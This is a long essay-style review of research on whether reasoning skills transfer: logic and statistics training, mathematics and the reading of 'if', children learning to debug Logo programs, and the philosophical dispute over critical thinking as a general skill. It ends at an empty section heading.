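Most people get this wrong. The A needs turning, because any number other than 4 on its back would break the rule. So does the 7, because there might be an A on its back. The B doesn't matter, because the rule doesn't apply to B. The 4 doesn't matter either, because no letter on its back could break the rule, although many people want to turn it.

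The task resembles reviewing. Suppose a report states that a director signed every contract worth more than £10,000. A reviewer checking this needs to look at the large contracts and the ones without a director's signature, and can ignore small contracts and signed ones. People find versions like this much easier. When Cheng and Holyoak (1985) replaced the letters and numbers with an abstract rule about permission (to take action A, one must first satisfy P), about 60% solved it, compared with 20% for the original cards.

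Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986) then asked whether teaching logic would help. After a logic course of about 40 hours, which covered valid and invalid ways of reasoning from an "if" sentence, students showed no statistically significant improvement on four selection tasks. Lehman and colleagues report that a brief lesson on how obligations work did help, particularly on problems that people could interpret in terms of obligations. So students could learn to make the right checks, but a course on the rules of logic was a poor way to teach this skill.

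This famous result may be less general than it looks. Attridge and Inglis point out that some researchers, including Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), doubt that the selection task measures reasoning about "if" at all. Other tests also provide contrary evidence. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) compared a traditional undergraduate logic course with one built around a graphical computer program, and reported significant transfer from the courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. Logic teaching can probably help with some reasoning, but someone who has passed a logic exam may still fail the selection task.

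### The law of large numbers

Teaching statistics gave much better results. The law of large numbers is the rule that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it comes from. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught this rule in sessions of about 25 minutes and then gave people 18 everyday problems, many of which involved commenting on somebody's reasoning.

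In one problem, Keith meets an old man who has played two slot machines for years and says the left one is fair and the right one fixed. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, loses on the left, wins on the right, and decides the old man has it backwards. A good criticism is that Keith's handful of plays is very weak evidence against years of experience. Respondents who only wondered whether the old man was lying earned no credit for statistical reasoning.

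The first experiment had 347 participants, both adults and high school students. Some read about sampling and watched the experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn, some read three worked examples, and some did both. Another group saw only a one-sentence definition of the law with a brief example, which tested whether a reminder would be enough.

| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those answers that were good |
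|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and worked examples | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all answers that were good, which was about 23% with no training and 46% with the full training. That is a large gain for 25 minutes of training. The reminder had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from participants guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear.

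The gain also extended to subjects the examples hadn't covered. All three worked examples were about things that can be measured objectively, such as sporting results, yet people improved just as much on problems about gambling and personal impressions, such as which college a student would enjoy. A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, varied the subject of the examples. The untrained group reasoned statistically in 53% of answers, compared with 72% for the group trained on chance devices, 81% for the group trained on measurable outcomes and 79% for the group trained on personal impressions. No group did especially well on the kind of problem it had trained on.

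The conditions were favourable, however, because people took the test straight after the lesson and the instructions told them that the law might help with many of the problems. Gick and Holyoak's students also did well once they had a hint. Fong and colleagues cautioned that a delay, or a narrower choice of subjects, might have tied the learning more closely to the examples.

In a later experiment, they removed the hint by disguising the test as a telephone survey about sport. They rang a random half of the 193 men on an introductory statistics course in the first week of term and the rest in the last week. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that he won the award after an exceptional year, and exceptional years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The share of men giving a statistical answer rose from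 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end. On a similar question about batting averages, it rose from 50% to 70%. The experiment had no comparison group from outside the course, but it is hard to think what else would have doubled the rate on the first question in one term.

A term of statistics did not improve students' answers to two other questions. One was about tie-breakers in squash, and the other asked them to critique a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation. A single question is weak evidence, but the critique question was the most like a critic's ordinary work.

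The researchers also checked whether people objected to errors that weren't there, which few studies of reasoning do. On seven problems, it would have been a mistake to object that the sample was too small. Almost nobody made this objection on three of them, and about 10% did on a fourth, with or without training. On the other three, about 16% of trained people made it, compared with about 10% of untrained people. Mistaken objections were generally more common in the second experiment, including among untrained students. The training therefore made people somewhat more likely to object to small samples, but in the first experiment mistaken objections increased much less than good answers did.

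### Two years of graduate school

If 25 minutes can do this much, years of specialised study might do more, and different subjects should improve different kinds of reasoning. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan at the start of their courses and again two years later. The second round included 77 law students, 87 medical students, 24 psychologists and 18 chemists.

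Many of the questions required students to criticise an argument. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to choose the fact that would most weaken this defence. The answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size, which are in effect the control group the mayor left out.

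Psychology students improved dramatically on questions about statistics and research methods, and medical students improved substantially, but law and chemistry students did not reliably improve. Lehman and colleagues attribute the differences to what each course teaches. Medical students constantly hear about false positives and about habits that go together, such as smoking and drinking coffee, while early chemistry training deals mostly with causes that always produce their effects. The law result is the most interesting here because lawyers criticise arguments for a living, yet two years of learning to do so did not make students reliably better at noticing a missing comparison.

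On selection tasks and related problems, the law, medical and psychology students improved over the two years and the chemistry students did not. That pattern is less secure, because the differences between the four subjects were not statistically significant. A replication at the University of California at Los Angeles found an unexpected split within psychology. In branches such as social and clinical psychology, third-year students averaged 64% on statistics and methods, and first-years averaged 41%. In branches closer to natural science, third-years averaged 36% and first-years 47%. The split is best treated as tentative, because the second comparison involved only 17 people and the researchers divided the psychologists after seeing that the overall gain was smaller than at Michigan.

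Lehman and Nisbett (1990) followed undergraduates for four years and found that natural science students who took more mathematics courses improved more on selection problems. But Attridge and Inglis note that the test had only four such problems and the sample included no mathematics students.

### Mathematics and the meaning of "if"

Attridge and Inglis tried to fill that gap. In England, students can give up mathematics at 16, and those who continue usually take it as one of three or four A-levels, the two-year courses that lead to university. The researchers recruited 77 students taking mathematics and 47 taking English literature without mathematics, and tested them at the start and end of the first year. Forty-four mathematics students and 38 literature students took part both times.

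The test contained 32 short arguments about imaginary pairs of letters and numbers, eight of each of four types. Students had to decide whether each conclusion necessarily followed. The table illustrates each type with the rule "If the letter is A, then the number is 3" and gives the change among mathematics students in standard deviations.

| Inference | Example | Does it follow? | Change over the year |
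|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The letter is A, so the number is 3 | Yes | Accepted more often (0.41) |
| Denial of the antecedent | The letter is not A, so the number is not 3 | No | Rejected more often (0.61) |
| Affirmation of the consequent | The number is 3, so the letter is A | No | Rejected more often (0.47) |
| Modus tollens | The number is not 3, so the letter is not A | Yes | Rejected more often (0.45) |

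The two middle arguments are invalid because the rule allows other letters to go with a 3. Modus tollens is valid because an A would require a 3, and the number isn't 3. So the mathematics students improved on three types of argument and got worse on the fourth. The literature students did not change significantly on any.

Attridge and Inglis argue that the mathematics students had changed how they read the word "if". If the students had simply become more logical, they would have accepted modus tollens more often. Logicians read "if p then q" as a material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false. On the biconditional reading, "if" means "if and only if", and all four arguments are valid. Some people read the sentence as "p and q". On what psychologists call the defective reading, the sentence applies only when p is true and is irrelevant otherwise, so someone who reads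 it that way will accept modus ponens but see no reason to accept the other three arguments.

Attridge and Inglis scored each student's answers against all four readings. Agreement with the defective reading rose by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for the logicians' reading. Psychologists regard the defective reading as fairly sophisticated, despite its name. A person who holds it can still reach the modus tollens conclusion in more steps, by supposing that the letter is A, deducing that the number is 3, noticing the contradiction, and giving up the supposition.

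A critic who made the same change would seem to have improved a great deal. Rejecting an argument amounts to flagging an error, so each reading, if applied with perfect consistency, has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate by the logicians' standard.

| Reading of "if p then q" | Invalid arguments rejected | Valid arguments rejected | Score out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 32 |
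| Defective | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 24 |
| Biconditional | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 |
| "p and q" | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 16 |

Moving from the biconditional to the defective reading raises the score from 16 to 24. The reviewer now catches every bad argument but also objects to half of the good ones. Real students are never this consistent. The changes in the study were in the same direction but far smaller.

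Modus tollens matters outside puzzles too. A legal memo might argue that the supplier's system logs every notice it receives, that the log contains no notice, and that the supplier therefore received none. A critic can reasonably question whether the system logs every notice. But a critic who accepts that it does and still says the conclusion doesn't follow is reporting an error that doesn't exist.

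The students probably did not learn the new reading from lessons in logic, since Attridge and Inglis checked 929 examination questions from the course and found only one with an explicit "if … then" sentence. They suggest that the habit comes from ordinary algebra. To solve x² + 8x + 19 = 0, a student assumes that the equation holds, rewrites it as (x + 4)² + 3 = 0, and sees that no real number satisfies it. Reasoning forwards in this way, from an assumption to its consequences, is practice at modus ponens. Students rarely have to reason backwards until they meet proof by contradiction.

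This explanation is plausible, though the study did not test it directly. The mathematics students began with higher scores on Raven's matrices and on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, but the groups still changed differently after controlling for these scores and earlier exam grades. Improvement on either test did not explain the new way of reasoning either. The main weakness is that the students had chosen their subjects, so perhaps only people who want to study mathematics learn this way of reasoning from it.

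### Proof-based mathematics in Cyprus

Students in Cyprus have less choice about studying mathematics, because everyone there takes it until 18, at either high or low intensity. *The development of reasoning skills during compulsory 16 to 18 mathematics education* (Attridge, Doritou and Inglis) followed 188 students at one school there for two years. In the first year, the high-intensity group had seven 45-minute lessons a week and the low-intensity group had three. Unlike the English course, the high-intensity course also included a lot of traditional geometry, with definitions, theorems and formal proofs.

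The two groups started with similar scores on the same 32 arguments. Over the two years, the high-intensity students moved towards the logicians' reading of "if" by 0.69 standard deviations, and this time they did not move significantly towards the defective reading. The low-intensity students did not change on either. Attridge and colleagues think that the proofs made the difference. That is plausible, since students need modus tollens for proofs, but the evidence is limited. A direct test found no significant difference between the changes on the two readings, and only 44 high-intensity students completed the task all three times.

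The researchers also gave the students arguments about familiar things, some with believable conclusions and some without. For example, "All mammals breathe, dogs breathe, so dogs are mammals" is tempting to accept because its conclusion is true, although the reasoning is invalid. To measure belief bias, they took the number of correct answers on arguments where belief favoured the right answer and subtracted the number on arguments where it favoured the wrong one. This score fell from 1.84 to 0.98 (the maximum is 4) among high-intensity students and did not change significantly in the low-intensity group.

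The high-intensity students' total scores on these arguments did not rise, so any gains on the arguments where belief misled them must have been offset by losses on others. They averaged about 7 out of 12 over the study, when guessing would give 6. They relied less on what they already believed, as a critic should when judging an argument's reasoning, but they did not get better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

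The study also cannot separate the effect of the course's content from that of the hours spent on it or the students' interest, since they still chose their level. Comparing people at different stages of a mathematical career doesn't solve this problem. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, a 2020 study, compared groups ranging from introductory students to professors on problems that included Wason's four-card task. It presents the advanced groups' experience with rigorous proof as a possible source of specific reasoning skills, one worth investigating. But those groups had already chosen harder mathematics at school, so any difference between them and the others could have existed before the training.

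### Why statistics carries over better than logic

Lehman and colleagues think formal teaching works best when it refines a rule that people have already partly learned from experience. Nearly everyone knows that twenty meals are a better guide to a restaurant than one, and a lesson on sampling makes this knowledge more precise and easier to apply. Everyday speech doesn't prepare people for the logicians' "if", which makes "If Paris is in Spain, then cats can fly" true simply because Paris is not in Spain. People do have long experience of permissions and obligations, which would explain why a short lesson about obligations helped with the selection task when a logic course did not.

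Statistical problems also often contain clues that a statistical rule applies. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) argued that people are more likely to think statistically when it is clear what is being sampled and that chance plays a part. In the first experiment by Fong and colleagues, people used statistical reasoning in 75% of answers about chance devices, 48% of answers about measurable outcomes and 33% of answers about personal impressions. When they reasoned statistically, the quality of their answers did not differ significantly across the three types of problem.

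Another of their experiments isolated the effect of a clue. They asked students with no statistical training why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed on going back. Only 5% mentioned chance. In a version where the traveller chose dishes by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% did. The clue made more students think of chance but did not improve the quality of their explanations. Among research staff with years of statistical training, most of whom had doctorates, 80% gave a statistical answer even without the clue. The staff differed from the students in much more than statistical training, but the pattern fits the tumour experiments, in which recognising that an idea applied was often harder than using it.

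Part of statistics' advantage may come from the tests, though. Fong and colleagues chose problems that some untrained people already answered statistically, and they gave credit for partial insight. Answers to the selection task are either right or wrong, and only about a fifth of people solve the original version. A modest gain in understanding would show up on Fong and colleagues' problems but could easily be missed on the selection task. Fong and colleagues accept that a brief lesson may help only with problems within people's reach. On this evidence, 25 minutes on sampling should help a reviewer who already half suspects that three late deliveries are too few to condemn a supplier. There is much less reason to expect it to help with a flaw the reviewer would never have thought of.

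## Teaching children to debug programs

Debugging means finding and correcting the errors in a computer program. Its core is searching a long piece of work for the place where it goes wrong. Lessons in logic and statistics teach rules for judging a conclusion, but not how to do this search. Debugging also takes place in a formal domain, since anyone can check a correction by running the program. Children who learn to debug are therefore the closest human counterpart to a model that learns to find errors in code.

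### The hopes for Logo

In the early 1980s, many schools taught children to program, hoping to improve their thinking. A popular language was Logo, in which typed commands such as FORWARD 50 and RIGHT 90 move a "turtle" that draws lines on the screen. Its best-known advocate, Seymour Papert, argued in *Mindstorms* (1980) that children would pick up powerful general ideas by exploring the language without organised lessons. Feurzeig, Horwitz and Nickerson (1981) listed seven benefits of programming, including the idea that correcting errors is a constructive activity that people can plan, whatever the problem.

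Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, separated this hope into two claims. The weaker claim was that programming might improve thinking if teachers used it to teach thinking skills, which they found plausible but untested. The stronger claim, which schools were mostly relying on, was that children's own exploration would be enough. In a separate critique, Pea and Kurland (1984) noted that several million American children were learning to program each year, mainly because schools assumed it would improve their thinking.

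### Planning the classroom chores

Pea and Kurland tested the stronger claim at a private school in Manhattan. Their first study followed 32 pupils, half aged eight or nine and half aged eleven or twelve. Half of each age group learned Logo in class, and spent an average of about 30 hours programming over the year.

Each child looked at a map of a classroom and planned how one person could do six chores, such as watering the plants and washing the blackboards, while walking as little as possible. Doing one chore after another works badly, because a good plan combines parts of different chores that lie close together. The children could make as many plans as they liked, so they had to look for faults in their own work and decide whether to try again. Pea and Kurland scored each plan by its length:

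route efficiency = 100 − 100 × (planned distance − shortest distance) / shortest distance

A route 20% longer than necessary scores 80. The table gives the average score for the children's last plans. Scores can exceed 100 because the researchers had to estimate distances for chores that a child forgot.

| Group | First session | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 |
| Younger, no Logo | 46.8 | 67.4 |
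| Older, Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 |
| Older, no Logo | 80.5 | 100.0 |

The Logo children scored higher in both sessions, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the other children improved slightly more between sessions. With 16 children in each group, only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation, would have had a good chance of reaching significance. The first session was also not a clean baseline, because the Logo children had already been programming for about two months and the researchers had picked those who spent the most time on it.

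The second study gave programming a better chance of showing a benefit. The teachers gave more direct lessons in Logo, and Pea and Kurland made the chore task more like programming. Sixty-four children, half of whom had learned Logo, each made three plans by directing an imaginary robot with commands such as WALK TO THE SHELF and PICK UP THE SPONGE. The computer rejected impossible commands at once and reported how long each finished plan would take. Half the children could also watch the robot carry out their plan step by step.

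If Logo had taught the children to debug, they should have checked their plans more often than the others and improved them by keeping the good parts. Pea and Kurland found no significant difference on either measure. The second and third plans overlapped by an average of 49% in the Logo groups and 45% in the others. The third plan would have taken the robot an average of 1,162 seconds in the Logo groups and 1,135 in the others, compared with about 900 for the best possible plan. The children rarely asked for the help available. In every subgroup, they asked to see the list of their moves less than once per plan on average, although a message on the screen always offered it.

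These results are evidence against the idea that a year of Logo makes children better planners in general. They are weaker evidence about debugging, because nobody planted an error for the children to find.

### Had the children learned to program?

Pea and Kurland thought the most likely problem was discovery teaching, in which pupils explore and the teacher mainly answers questions. They admitted that their studies could not distinguish its effects from those of too little time or shortcomings in Logo itself. Daniel Watt, who had written a book on learning with Logo, told Education Week (1983) that Logo needed a lot of planning and good educators to work.

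A simpler explanation is that many children had not learned much Logo. According to the National Research Council, many of the Logo studies did not check how much pupils had learned, and those that did often found that pupils knew too little of the language for anything to transfer. Kurland et al. (1986), who studied high-school students for a year, also tied transfer to real proficiency in programming.

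So the early failures could mean either that error-finding skill does not transfer beyond the domain where people learn it, or that the children never acquired it. To tell which, researchers would have to first teach debugging successfully and then test the skill in another domain.

### Writing the procedure down

In *Cognitive Objectives in a LOGO Debugging Curriculum* (1988), David Klahr and Sharon Carver first worked out what a person has to know and do to debug a program, in enough detail to write the procedure as a computer simulation. Suppose a child wants a square and writes FORWARD 50 four times, with a turn after each, but types RIGHT 60 instead of RIGHT 90 for the third turn. The procedure goes as follows.

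1. Compare the outcome with the goal. The child runs the program and sees that the shape on the screen is not a square.
2. Describe the discrepancy. The first three sides are right, but the fourth goes off at the wrong angle.
3. Propose a type of bug. A wrong angle suggests a faulty turn, so the child can ignore the four FORWARD commands.
4. Locate it. The trouble starts after the third side, which points to the third turn.
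5. Correct it. The child changes 60 to 90.
6. Test again. The child runs the program to see whether the square is now complete.

The description in step 2 helps the most because it narrows the search from eight commands to one. A child who only knows that the drawing is "wrong" has to read every line or change things at random.

In pilot studies of two Logo courses, pupils did not discover an effective way of debugging for themselves. Klahr and Carver then designed lessons that taught the components of debugging directly. Primary-school children who had these lessons became better at debugging Logo programs, and also at correcting written instructions that had nothing to do with computers. For example, a child might have to find and change the faulty line in directions that should take a visitor to the school but lead to the library.

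This is better evidence about critique than most transfer research provides, because both the training and the test involved finding errors. Klahr and Carver also specified the components before teaching them, which avoids the usual weakness of the shared-elements account.

But the skill did not have to transfer very far. *The Effect of Experience on Across-Domain Transfer of Diagnostic Skill* (Lee and Pennington, 1993) reports a criticism by Singley and Anderson (1989) that the training and transfer problems shared surface features. A Logo program and a set of directions are both lists of commands for reaching a goal. The evidence that direct teaching caused the improvement is also weaker than the evidence that the children improved, because the discovery-based pilot courses were separate from the later studies and could have differed from them in other ways.

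De Corte, Verschaffel and Schrooten (1992) reached a similar conclusion about teaching in *Kognitive Effekte computergestützten Lernens*. They reviewed the Logo research, where early findings were disappointing and later ones were more positive, and gave strong teaching much of the credit for the later results.

### Ten years of practice

People may also acquire a transferable procedure without being taught it directly. Lee and Pennington compared eight graduate students in computing, who had been programming for 9.9 years on average, with eight graduate students in English literature who had never programmed. Nobody in either group knew any electronics. Each person had information on how the parts should work and looked for the faulty line in five programs and the faulty component in five circuits.

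Two coders rated how each person searched. Random testing scored 0, working steadily forwards or backwards through the parts scored 1, and concentrating on the region where the output was wrong scored 2. People scored 3 if they also worked out from how the output was wrong which parts could have produced it, much as a child trained by Klahr and Carver would trace an incorrect angle to the turn that produced it.

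The programmers averaged 2.8 on both programs and circuits, while the literature students averaged 1.5 on both. When the raters disagreed, Lee and Pennington used the lower score for programmers and the higher score for literature students, so their scoring did not create the gap. The groups also had similar scores on the verbal, quantitative and analytic parts of a graduate admissions test.

Lee and Pennington concluded that extensive practice in one domain can produce a general diagnostic skill that transfers without prompting. This is plausible, and would help explain why 30 hours of Logo had so little effect. But the participants had chosen their subjects, and people who enjoy tracing faults may be more likely to spend ten years programming. The groups' similar test scores don't rule that out. The study also measured how people searched, not whether they found the fault. The literature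 students could solve the problems too, though their sessions took about twice as long.

Everyone also knew that each program or circuit contained exactly one fault, so the study could not measure how often people would report faults in work that had none.

### The average effect of learning to program

Reviews of programming courses in general have found more favourable results than Pea and Kurland did. An early meta-analysis by Liao and Bright (1991), covering languages such as Logo, BASIC and Pascal, found that pupils who learned to program gained 0.41 standard deviations more in cognitive skills than those who did not.

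The largest later analysis, *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019), combined 539 effects from 105 studies, using a model that accounts for dependence between results from the same study. The overall effect was g = 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.61). The effect was 0.75 (0.39 to 1.11) for near transfer and 0.47 (0.35 to 0.59) for far transfer. A far-transfer effect of that size would move an average pupil past about 68% of the comparison group.

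The average effect of 0.47 for programming is much larger than the effects of working-memory training. It is also larger than the early estimate for chess, which shrank to almost nothing when researchers counted only studies with active control groups. The programming average includes studies with both active and passive controls, so some of it could be a placebo effect. But programming courses often teach explicit methods, which chess lessons seldom do, so this is not a good reason to dismiss the whole effect.

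However, the figure does not estimate the benefit for critique. Scherer and colleagues included tests of creativity, mathematics, spatial skill and reasoning, and found the smallest benefits for literacy and general school achievement. A child could improve on all of these without getting better at finding a bad inference in a page of prose. The same team's later paper, *A meta-analysis of teaching and learning computer programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Viveros, 2020), compares ways of teaching programming, so it does not estimate that benefit either.

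### Work that nobody can run

Like a computer program, Klahr and Carver's written instructions and Lee and Pennington's circuits each had a stated goal and an outcome that people could compare with it. Children could see that the directions led to the wrong building, and the software showed the expected and actual output of each circuit side by side.

A policy paper might argue that free buses will reduce traffic here because traffic fell by 10% in a neighbouring town after it made buses free. Three pages earlier, the paper mentions that the other town opened a ring road in the same month. The argument has a clear goal, to show that free buses would work, but unlike a program, it produces no output to compare with that goal. A reader who misses the significance of the ring road sees no discrepancy to describe and has no reason to start searching for an error.

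Once somebody points out that the paper has not shown what caused the fall, the debugging procedure becomes useful again. A reader can identify the fault as a rival cause, locate it at the word "so", and correct it, perhaps by comparing towns that built ring roads but left bus fares unchanged. The final step, testing the correction, is weak because the reader must reread the argument with the same judgement that may have missed the problem the first time.

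Written arguments can be tested in ways that partly substitute for running a program. A writer can compare a reader's summary of an essay with what the essay was meant to say, although this tests clarity rather than truth. A critic can try to imagine a case in which all the evidence is true and the conclusion false. This is the closest equivalent to running a program, but it only works if the critic thinks of the right case, here the ring road. The council could also introduce free buses and measure the traffic, but the result would come too late for the review, and a fall in traffic would not make the original reasoning sound.

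Some parts of open-ended work do have a goal and a visible outcome. If the council asked for three options and the paper gives two, or a footnote cites a table that contains a different number, a reviewer can compare what should be there with what is there. Debugging lessons should help most with faults like these. They help less with the ring road, where the hardest part is noticing that something is wrong.

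## Critical-thinking courses and the dispute over a general skill

Critical-thinking courses try to teach students to recognise a weak written argument without any output to reveal the fault, a skill that debugging lessons mostly leave out. Students typically learn to identify an argument's conclusion, state its unstated assumptions and judge whether the evidence supports it. They practise on a few subjects, and their teachers hope they will use the same methods in others. Since the early 1980s, philosophers of education have disagreed about whether such a course has any general skill to teach.

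### One flaw in two fields

When he was running for US president, Rudy Giuliani cited prostate cancer survival as evidence that American health care was superior. Five years after diagnosis, 82% of American patients were still alive, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom. Kuncel (2011), in *Measurement and Meaning of Critical Thinking*, explains that this comparison is misleading because American doctors found the cancer early with a screening test, while British doctors usually found it only once it caused symptoms. The five years therefore began at an earlier stage of the disease for American patients.

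Suppose a man will die of prostate cancer at 74 whatever his doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 71, he dies three years later and lowers the five-year survival rate. If a screening test finds the same cancer at 66, he is still alive five years later and raises the rate, even though he lives no longer. According to Kuncel, death rates from the disease were practically the same in the two countries.

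Suppose a city claims that its support scheme for struggling shops is better than its neighbour's. Five years after joining, 82% of its shops are still open, compared with 44% next door. But this city enrols a shop after one late rent payment, while the neighbour waits until creditors have gone to court. Here too, the figures measure survival from different starting points, so they don't show which scheme works better. Philosophers dispute whether someone who learns to find this flaw in medicine has learned anything that will help them find it in the shop figures.

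### McPeck's case against a general skill

The Canadian philosopher John McPeck argued in 1981 that there can be no general skill of thinking, because nobody can think about everything in general. "Thinking, by definition, is always thinking about something," he wrote, in a passage that Davies (2013) quotes and criticizes in *Critical thinking and the disciplines reconsidered*. This argument proves little on its own, because lifting is also always lifting something, yet a person who becomes stronger can lift many different things.

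McPeck gave better reasons in *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*. He compared a general reasoning ability to being "generally speedy". People can be quick at running, typing or changing a car's exhaust, but we don't credit anyone with a single skill of speediness behind all three. He also thought that educators confuse achievements with abilities. If we hear that someone reached a summit, we don't know whether they climbed or took a helicopter. Similarly, "she spotted the hidden assumption" describes a success without explaining it. Two people might spot a hidden assumption by using quite different knowledge. A cancer specialist might see through the survival rates because she knows about screening, and a bank manager might see through the shop figures because he knows how late creditors go to court.

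McPeck concluded that critical thinking consists mainly of knowledge of a subject, and that each field has its own standards for good reasoning. The example supports his claim about knowledge more clearly than his claim about standards. Nobody can work out from logic alone that British doctors waited for symptoms. The standards differ in detail, since a medical researcher would compare deaths across the whole population and an economist might compare similar shops inside and outside the scheme, but both would be correcting the same mistake.

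McPeck also denied that experiments alone could settle the matter. A Freudian therapist counts patients as cured when their behaviour no longer troubles them, while a behaviourist counts them as cured when the behaviour stops, so no neutral test can show whose therapy works better. He thought that tests of critical thinking likewise favour their authors' own definitions of it. The warning is fair for the standard tests, particularly because his main opponent, the American philosopher Robert Ennis, was the chief author of one family of them.

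Researchers could still test whether the skill transfers. They could teach students to find a particular flaw in medical arguments, ask economists to plant the same flaw in reports about shops, and have the economists judge the students' criticisms. McPeck took his criteria from the fields themselves, so he would have little reason to reject the result.

### Three kinds of subject specificity

Ennis defined critical thinking as the correct assessment of statements and believed that general principles could help people do it. In 1989, Ennis separated three claims that people had conflated when they called critical thinking "subject specific".

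| Version | Claim | What it implies for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | People rarely carry a thinking skill into a new subject unless they know the subject and have practised making the transfer | A student trained on the cancer figures will probably miss the flaw in the shop figures |
| Epistemological | Different fields accept different kinds of reasons | Doctors and economists will want different evidence before they accept a corrected comparison |
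| Conceptual | A general thinking skill makes no sense, because thinking always has a subject | Even someone who finds both flaws has not used one skill twice |

Ennis saw valuable insights in the domain and epistemological versions but thought all three were too vague, because nobody had made clear what counts as a domain, a field or a subject. This is also a practical problem, because almost any success counts as transfer if cancer and heart disease are separate domains, but very little does if all of medicine is one domain. In his reply, *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1990), McPeck welcomed the attempt to clarify the terms.

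The domain version makes transfer difficult but not impossible, so it is compatible with teaching general principles. In a later paper, Ennis recommends teaching critical thinking both in a separate course and within ordinary subjects, with explicit principles and varied examples. On this view, a teacher should state the rule "check that both groups started at the same stage" and have students practise it on cases about patients, shops and several other subjects. Both philosophers would expect a student who has never heard of screening to struggle with Giuliani's claim, but they disagree about how much knowing the rule would help.

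Harvey Siegel (1988) was more optimistic than Ennis. He argued that fallacies such as hasty generalisation lie in an argument's form rather than its content, so people who can identify them in one subject can easily do so in another. Sharon Bailin (2002) objected to treating critical thinking as a set of procedures, because people can carry out any procedure uncritically. The cancer figures illustrate her point. A student who has learned to ask whether both groups start from the same point may answer that they do, since both countries count from diagnosis, and move on. The rule works only for someone who realises that diagnosis comes at different stages of the disease in the two countries. Siegel is right that the two arguments share a form, but people need knowledge of each subject to recognise it.

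### Davies's reply

Tim Moore, who shares much of McPeck's view, interviewed about six academics in each of philosophy, history, and literary and cultural studies. A philosopher described being critical as telling people when their reasons don't support their conclusion. A historian talked about using sources to construct a picture of the past. A literary scholar said students ask why Shakespeare's plays have value, not whether he was a deficient playwright. Moore concluded that "critical thinking" is a loose name for many practices, and that students need the flexibility to move between them.

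Davies replied with a parody, in which he noted that printers' fonts also vary a great deal and can be hard to define, but it doesn't follow that "font" is not a useful general concept. He is right about the concept, but a concept can be general and useful without there being a general skill to match it. For example, "sport" is a useful general concept, but years of swimming do little to improve a person's archery.

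Davies's other reply is more persuasive. In *An 'infusion' approach to critical thinking* (2006), he argues that the debate rests on a false choice, because critical thinking can involve both general principles and the ways each discipline uses them. That fits the example, where a student needs both the rule about starting points and some knowledge of how doctors find cancer. In 2013, Davies went further, claiming that the general skill fully explains the varieties found in the disciplines. This is harder to accept, since asking why a play has value does not look like checking an inference. Even the more moderate position does not settle how much a course in general principles would achieve, which depends on how often students lack those principles and how often they lack knowledge of the subject.

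### Knowing the advice but not being able to follow it

The psychologist Daniel Willingham applied McPeck's point about knowledge to learning. In *Critical Thinking* (2008), he argues that a student who is often told to "look at the issue from multiple perspectives" will learn that he ought to do so, but won't be able to if he knows little about the issue. For example, someone who knows nothing about cancer screening can look for another explanation of the survival rates and find none.

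One of his examples is a puzzle about a school band with between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one musician over, but rows of five leave none. To solve it, you find the lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3, which is 24, and then look for a multiple of 24 that becomes divisible by five when you add one. The answer is 145. The participants had already read a worked solution to a problem about garden vegetables that used the same method, but only 19% solved the band problem.

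When the experimenters told participants that the two problems were similar, only 35% solved the target problem, whereas a comparable hint helped most of Gick and Holyoak's students solve the tumour problem. Recognising that an idea is relevant can therefore be the main obstacle in one task and only part of the difficulty in another, so telling a critic to look for a particular flaw may not be enough.

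Long familiarity can remove both obstacles. In another puzzle, a treasure hunter has to find the way back out of a cave. About 75% of American students thought of leaving a trail of sand, compared with 25% of Chinese students. The researchers suggested that the Americans knew the idea from *Hansel and Gretel*. When the researchers used a puzzle based on a Chinese folk tale, the percentages reversed. The Americans had never studied trail-leaving as a principle, but they knew the story well enough to apply its solution to a puzzle about a cave and treasure.

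Willingham's later article, *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), gives general principles a little more credit. He accepts that some hold in every field. For example, it is always a mistake to conclude "A" from "if A then B" and "B". But people often don't notice when a principle applies, and they need subject knowledge to use it. Every science student can learn that a control group should resemble the treated group in all relevant ways, but a researcher has to know the subject to decide whether age, sex or concentration is relevant to a particular experiment. The need for subject knowledge would be less of an obstacle for a language model if it had extensive knowledge of every field.

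Neurologists diagnose heart patients poorly, but Willingham notes that experts still do better than novices in a neighbouring field, so some of their knowledge carries over. He thinks the evidence favours the view that critical thinking is a collection of specific skills rather than a general one, but he doesn't consider the question settled. He advises teachers to choose particular critical-thinking tasks in each subject, teach the knowledge those tasks require, and let students practise them for at least three to five years.

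### What the courses achieve

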